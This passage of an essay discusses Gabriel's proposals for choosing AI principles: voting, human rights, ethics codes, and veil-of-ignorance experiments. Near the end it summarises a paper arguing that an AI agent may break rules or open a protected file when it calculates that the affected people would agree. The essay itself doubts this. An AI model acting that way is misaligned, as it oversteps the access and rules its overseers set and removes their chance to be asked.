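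Proportional rules protect minorities better than counting approvals does. But they work well for parliaments partly because the elected members can argue and compromise afterwards. If some winning principles require an AI system to allow offensive speech and others require it to block such speech, the system has to resolve the conflict itself. Voters would therefore also need to decide which principles take priority, or choose between complete constitutions. Bachmann and colleagues offer multi-winner voting as a toolbox and do not recommend a particular rule. Arrow's theorem gives reason to doubt that any rule has every attractive property.

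### Who votes, and who decides how

Gabriel asks whether individuals or states should vote, and leaves the question open. If each state had one vote, Iceland would have as much say as India, whereas a vote for each person would give India and China together more than a third of the total. Votes by states also add little legitimacy when a government is not accountable to its people.

Huang and colleagues limited their trial to the United States partly because several of them lived there and knew the country, and they say its results don't represent people elsewhere. That limit is reasonable for an experiment, but people all over the world use the same models. Bachmann and colleagues count everyone affected as a stakeholder, including the general public, but leave open how to identify these people and how much weight each should have, which is Seth Baum's question of standing.

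People could vote on who votes and by what rule, but they would need a rule for that vote too. Gabriel acknowledges this risk of regress. Steingrüber and Baum call it a bootstrapping problem. They argue that a democratic procedure rests on contestable assumptions, such as equality, and can't justify its results unless the procedure itself is justified. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that a deliberative council with expert advisers could decide how much weight different groups get, but someone would have to appoint the council.

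Gabriel's reply draws on Amartya Sen, who thinks there will probably never be a perfect way to turn individual views into a collective decision. On this view, designing the rules is an art. People can debate the strengths and weaknesses of different proposals and back the ones that do best.

This is a good answer to anyone who wants a flawless rule before starting, but it is less convincing to someone who asks why they should accept this particular imperfect one. A better answer may be that people can authorise a procedure after it has begun. No country's first electorate voted on who should belong to it, and many countries have since widened theirs. If people can change the rules of an AI vote, and those it left out can join, the first round needs much less justification, unless it produces a system that nobody can later alter.

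### Mistaken and oppressive majorities

The jury theorem also works in reverse. If each of the 101 voters has only a 40 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right about 2 per cent of the time. A vote could therefore build a common moral mistake into a powerful system and give that mistake democratic authority.

One way to avoid locking an AI system into the values of its time is to keep updating it. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) asks readers to imagine that researchers had built AI in 1956 with the values of the time, and that it had been used as widely as language models are now. Freedman instead trains a small model of each participant's preferences and forms a jury of these models, which ranks possible answers and picks one by a voting rule. Developers later ask new people a few questions and add models of their preferences to the jury. In tests with simulated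 people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, both the make-up of the jury and the voting rule could substantially change the outcome.

Updating stops old mistakes from becoming permanent, but the jury follows opinion wherever it goes, even towards greater cruelty. The jury is also closer to the aggregating version, since the models vote while the system runs and nobody has to defend a view. Regular public votes on the constitution would also let principles change, and would give people who notice a mistake the chance to persuade everyone else. That chance is probably the best reason to want debate as well as voting, though it doesn't guarantee that they will succeed.

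A majority can also knowingly choose principles that harm a minority. Constitutions usually address this by protecting some rights from majority vote, and human rights could limit AI principles in the same way. Another option is to require broad agreement, as group-aware consensus does. But Steingrüber and Baum point out that people who disagree deeply may agree only on principles too minimal to regulate an AI system. If designers then add what is missing, they are again imposing values that some people reject.

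### Consultation and consent

Anthropic and OpenAI asked for the public's views, but both kept the final decision. Bachmann and colleagues exclude the developer from the stakeholders in their model because it ultimately decides what the system does. By Gabriel's distinction, such exercises can help justify a company's principles by providing evidence of what people find acceptable, but they do little to make those principles legitimate. A thousand people can represent a country statistically, but the rest of the country did not choose them to decide anything. Huang and colleagues seem aware of this, and avoid claiming that their participants expressed the will of the American public.

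Both companies released their data, so outsiders can check which views they left out. This makes the companies easier to criticise but doesn't oblige them to change anything. A parliament could oblige them by passing the principles into law, but that would raise Gabriel's worry about real politics again.

Whether AI principles need this kind of authority depends on the system. Steingrüber and Baum say that the argument from coercion, which they consider the most promising one for democratic alignment, requires four claims:

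- A developer can coerce people through the norms it gives an AI system.
- This coercion would be unjustified.
- A democratic procedure can justify it.
- Leaving the norms to moral experts cannot prevent it.

Steingrüber and Baum find problems with all four. The last looks weakest, since people who can easily switch systems are not coerced, whoever chose the norms. They conclude that neither experts nor the public may be enough alone, and suggest combining the two, at least in some settings, with safeguards against AI monopolies.

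When a government uses an AI system to decide who receives welfare payments or parole, the people subject to its decisions cannot take their case to a rival system. They therefore have a much better claim to vote on its principles than people who can switch to another system.

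## The two rivals: shared principles and the veil of ignorance

People with a strong claim to vote on an AI system's principles can still lose the vote and have to live under principles they reject. Gabriel proposes two other approaches, which look for principles that everyone could accept. One starts from what people with different beliefs already agree on, and the other from what they would agree on if they didn't know who they were.

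### Human rights as common ground

Gabriel first considers aligning each AI system with the principles of justice of the society that uses it. Americans already do something like this when they criticise parole algorithms for departing from their criminal justice system's idea of fairness. But some societies widely support oppressive practices, and controlling a territory does not give a government the right to build those practices into AI. Societies with decent principles also disagree with one another, sometimes violently. And AI may be hard to divide along national borders. Governments have changed how the Internet works in their own countries, but its basic protocols still shape its use everywhere.

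Gabriel therefore looks for principles with global support, and considers human rights the best candidate. Most people accept that individuals deserve some protection from violence, and perhaps also that everyone is entitled to food, shelter, health care and education. Some accept this because they believe human life is sacred, others because they see rights as a contract between citizens and the state or as a proven way to reduce harm. Writers have defended human rights from within African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Gabriel said this agreement exists because all people are physically vulnerable and need protection, particularly from violence by states.

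It is hard to get enough guidance from rights that everyone accepts. Negative rights, which forbid harming people, have wide support but only rule out certain acts. A system that schedules hospital operations could respect all of them and still have no rule for deciding which patient goes first. Positive rights, such as a right to health care, would give designers more to work towards, but far fewer people support them. Designers can therefore get more guidance only by giving up some of the agreement that made human rights attractive.

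Human rights also mainly concern what states owe to individuals, so it is unclear what they require of a chatbot or the company that sells it. Gabriel cites the philosopher Henry Shue, who thinks human rights guarantee protection against "standard threats" and that these threats can change. If digital technologies create new threats, people may have a claim to protections they have never demanded from a state. This is a sensible way to extend the doctrine, but people would have to agree on which threats count, and their existing agreement about human rights doesn't settle that.

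### Agreement among AI ethics codes

One could also look for consensus in the AI ethics codes that companies, governments and other organisations have written. Gabriel relies on a 2019 review by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, who analysed 84 of these documents and found that they converged on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy.

They also found that the documents differed about what the principles meant, why they mattered, whom they applied to and how to implement them. An overlapping consensus lets everyone keep their own reasons for a principle, so differences about why it matters are harmless, but differences about what it means are a bigger problem. Two banks that both promised fair lending systems would need to build different ones if the first meant that the system must not be biased against any group and the second meant that poorer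 people must end up with more access to credit.

The codes are also weak evidence of what most people think. Private industry wrote the largest share, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented. Gabriel concludes that talk of an overlapping consensus on AI may be premature. In the interview, he warned against mistaking a "Western centric, affluent view of ethics" for global agreement.

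Later work gives little reason to revise that verdict. Westerstrand (2024), in *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, draws on several reviews of AI guidelines and reports that many of their principles overlap but that organisations interpret them differently. Most of the guidelines in one review neglected AI's effects on democracy and political deliberation. Westerstrand adds that guidelines rarely explain the reasoning behind their principles. This matters a lot for Gabriel's purposes because, without those reasons, we can't tell whether people reached the same principle from their own moral starting points or the organisations copied one another.

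### Choosing without knowing your position

Rawls's veil of ignorance stops people from choosing principles that favour themselves. Gabriel imagines people behind it who do not know whether they will be rich or poor, or whether they will be Christian, utilitarian or Kantian.

Gabriel expects people behind the veil of ignorance to choose different principles for different kinds of AI, such as a personal assistant and a system that helps run public welfare. But they would probably want all AI to be safe, and would rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he suggests they would want opportunities for human control, because they would still know that they had their own lives to lead. They might also oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. On the strongest version of this idea, AI would have to benefit the world's worst-off people to count as aligned.

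That last expectation follows Rawls, who thought people behind the veil would protect themselves against the worst outcome. The economist John Harsanyi predicted that they would maximise the total instead. Suppose four people harvest 10, 20, 30 and 40 trees, and an AI assistant can add either 8 trees to the smallest harvest or 20 to the largest. Helping the smallest gives a total of 108 trees, and helping the largest gives 120. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the four would get 27 trees on average in the first case and 30 in the second, so on Harsanyi's view they should choose to help the largest. Rawls's chooser would help the smallest, because the worst position is then 18 trees rather than 10.

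### The tree-harvesting experiments

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), a team that included Gabriel, tested these predictions in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*. They recruited 2,508 people for five online studies and analysed the answers of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test.

Each participant joined a group of four players who harvested trees in separate fields, some much denser than others, and expected a bonus for every tree. The other three players were bots, although in four of the studies the researchers told participants that the other players were people. The participant then chose a principle for an AI assistant that could harvest trees for the group. The assistant could either help the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible, which in practice meant helping the players with the densest fields. Participants behind the veil chose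 before learning which field they had, and a control group chose afterwards.

| Study | Recruits | Version of the task | Odds ratio for helping the worst-off (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic, with results shown in charts | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | 890 | Basic, with a larger sample | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game with an avatar | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
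| 5 | 235 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | No significant effect |

An odds ratio above 1 means that people behind the veil were more likely than the control group to choose help for the worst-off. If half the control group chose it, a ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 72 per cent of those behind the veil did. The estimate of 9.3 comes from a small study and is very imprecise, so the ratios of 2.6 and 2.2 from the two large studies are better guides to the size of the effect. Most people behind the veil chose to help the worst-off, as Rawls predicted.

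In study 5, Weidinger and colleagues removed the verbal descriptions of the principles and left only charts of the results. The veil then had no significant effect, though the study was too small to rule out an effect of the size found in the two large studies. They suggest that people need a principle in words to reason about it morally. But the word "disadvantaged" in the original description may also have prompted some participants to choose the kinder-sounding option.

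To test whether people would also stand by their choice, the researchers gave each participant a new field at random after the harvest and asked which principle they would choose for another round. Some people who had first chosen to help the worst-off then got a dense field, where the other principle would have benefited them more. In study 2, 66 per cent of these people kept their principle if they had chosen behind the veil, against 30 per cent in the control group. People who had chosen the largest harvest and then got a sparse field mostly switched, whether they had chosen behind the veil (29 per cent kept their choice) or not (33 per cent).

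The gap between 66 and 30 per cent probably arises because the control participants in this comparison knew they were in a poor field when they voted to help poor fields. Many of them presumably voted in their own interest, and did so again when their position changed. This is some evidence that the veil stops people from choosing principles to suit themselves, as Rawls wanted. However, the second round was hypothetical, so nobody lost money by keeping the principle. Studies 4 and 5 found no significant difference between the groups in how often people kept their choice.

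### Fairness or insurance

Harsanyi's defenders could reply that he wanted people to maximise well-being, and an extra tree may be worth more to someone who has few. People who dislike risk might also help the worst-off in case they turn out to be among them. Weidinger and colleagues therefore measured participants' attitudes to risk. In study 1, risk attitudes accounted for 6.5 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, and political orientation accounted for even less. Whether participants mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51.2 per cent.

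That comparison is less decisive than it looks, because participants explained their choices after making them. Someone who has just chosen to help the worst-off will call the choice fair, whatever their motive was. Participants' motives are also unclear in Study 4, where the veil made them more likely to help the worst-off even though they knew that no other human would benefit. They may have been insuring themselves, or applying a habit of fairness to players who could not benefit from it.

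Other experiments have produced different results. Weidinger and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people behind a veil favoured a mixture, with a guaranteed minimum for everyone and the largest possible total above it. Their own participants had only two options and could not choose this mixture. In 2019 the psychologist Joshua Greene and two colleagues reported the finding stated in their paper's title, *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*. What people choose behind a veil may therefore depend a good deal on which options they see and what is at stake.

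There are further reasons not to generalise from the tree game. All the participants lived in the United Kingdom, came from a single online platform, and did one simple task for a bonus of at most £1.50. Nobody owned the assistant or had paid for its help, whereas real AI systems have owners and customers who may think they are entitled to more of the benefits.

A more basic limit is that participants still knew their religion, politics and moral convictions, even though they did not know their field. No experiment can make people forget what they believe, yet Gabriel turned to fair procedures because people disagree about morality. The studies show that uncertainty about one's position can reduce selfishness, but they provide much less evidence about whether a devout Catholic and a committed utilitarian would choose the same principles for an AI system that gives advice on euthanasia.

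### Agreement that nobody gave

Even if people would choose certain principles behind the veil, it does not follow that they have agreed to them. If you would have accepted a fair offer for your house last year, someone who never made that offer has no right to the house now. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised this kind of objection against Rawls in the 1970s, arguing that a hypothetical contract is not binding.

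In the interview, Gabriel distinguished what people would consent to from what they "actually have consented to". A defender of the veil can reply that it was only meant to show which principles are fair, and that people can have good reason to follow fair principles they never agreed to. This reply justifies using the veil to choose which principles to propose, but it does not give a company or government the authority to impose them.

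Rawls hoped that people would still endorse the principles once the veil was lifted, which would narrow the gap. The experiments offer some support for this, but in study 2 about a third of those who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst-off gave up that principle when the other principle would have benefited them more.

### Justifying AI to each person it affects

Gabriel has nevertheless continued in this direction. *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel, 2022) applies Rawls's principles for society to AI systems that help decide who gets parole, welfare or credit. A company could not justify such a system by its private goals alone. It would have to give reasons that people with different moral beliefs could accept, test the system before using it and explain its performance in non-technical terms.

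Westerstrand also starts from Rawls's finished principles and keeps his strict priority order, with basic liberties first, so an AI system should not, for example, enable mass surveillance even if the surveillance would benefit the worst-off. Both works derive fairly specific guidance from Rawls, but they take his answers as given and don't reconsider what people would choose for AI. Westerstrand also notes Amartya Sen's criticism that Rawls's theory applies poorly to global problems, which is awkward for a technology that people use across borders.

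In their 2025 paper, Gabriel and Keeling apply the demand for justification to alignment in general. They criticise two common aims, that AI should follow human intentions and that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. Suppose a tenant's AI assistant negotiates the rent with a landlord. It can be helpful to the tenant and honest with the landlord, but this doesn't settle how hard it may push, or whether it may exploit the landlord's obvious desperation. Gabriel and Keeling think such aims are incomplete. They also think the aims rest on the wrong kind of justification, because they ignore what developers owe to everyone the system affects. In their view, AI should instead follow whatever principles come out of a fair process.

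One version of the paper's abstract offers a "complete" set of principles, and another offers only a "fuller" one. The weaker claim is easier to believe, given Razeghi's evidence that principles often conflict or fail to decide a case.

### Simulated bargains

Consulting everyone is far too slow for an AI system that makes thousands of decisions a day. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) try to solve this problem in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, which Gabriel co-wrote. Contractualism here means doing what the affected people would agree to under ideal conditions, with full information and unlimited time. Since those conditions never hold, the paper proposes that AI systems approximate the agreement, with more effort when the stakes are high or the case is unusual. A system could apply an existing rule, which takes little effort, or simulate a negotiation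 between the people involved, which takes more. For new problems with many parties, it might have to consult actual people, for example in a citizens' assembly.

They suggest measuring the ideal agreement by multiplying together what each person gains from it, compared with having no agreement. Suppose one arrangement gives two people gains of 5 and 5, and another gives them 9 and 2. The second has the larger sum, 11 against 10, but the first has the larger product, 25 against 18. Multiplying favours balanced gains, and an arrangement that leaves anyone with no gain at all scores zero. The system should then choose the method of reasoning, *m*, with the highest expected value of:

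(gain of person 1 × gain of person 2 × …) − cost of using *m*

This is still aggregation by a fixed formula. It handles distribution better than adding up does, but it has the same problem with adapted preferences. It also measures gains from where people would be without an agreement, so someone with money and alternatives starts from a stronger position than someone with neither, and the formula doesn't correct for that.

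Levine and colleagues tested the idea on 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a protected file on a shared drive when its owner, a research collaborator, can't be reached. In the easy cases, following the usual rule and imagining a negotiation led to the same answer. In the hard ones, breaking the rule would benefit everyone. Models told to follow rules did well on the easy cases but badly on the hard ones. Models told to simulate a negotiation got nearly everything right but produced the most text. Models allowed to choose between the two methods fell in between, and on easy cases they were highly accurate while producing less text than models told to negotiate.

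The near-perfect score is not very surprising, because Levine and colleagues wrote the correct answers themselves and, for the hard cases, used the answer that an ideal negotiation would give. The experiment shows that models can reason this way when asked, but not that real people would accept the results. The file example also brings back the objection about hypothetical consent. The collaborator might well agree to the agent opening the file, but people protect files partly so that others have to ask.

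Their example of a noise ordinance is more convincing because the consent is real. A town bans noise after 10 p.m., but all the neighbours have agreed to a late party on New Year's Eve. An AI system that understood the purpose of the rule could allow an exception.

In the 2026 commentary *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin propose a modified version of the approach centred on impartial deliberation. They think it could identify principles for alignment and efficiently guide AI systems' moral reasoning. This seems a good change, since impartial people would have no reason to let the stronger party's bargaining position decide the terms. It also brings the approach closer to the veil of ignorance.

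Together, these works move Gabriel towards reasoned agreement and away from counting votes, though he never relied on votes alone. Fair processes can include voting, and Levine and colleagues would take many of an AI system's rules from democratic institutions. But they treat these rules as approximations of what people would agree to, so a system may set a rule aside when it calculates that people would agree to something else. Citizens who won a vote on a rule could reasonably object that the rule binds the system because they passed it, whether or not it matches a simulated agreement.
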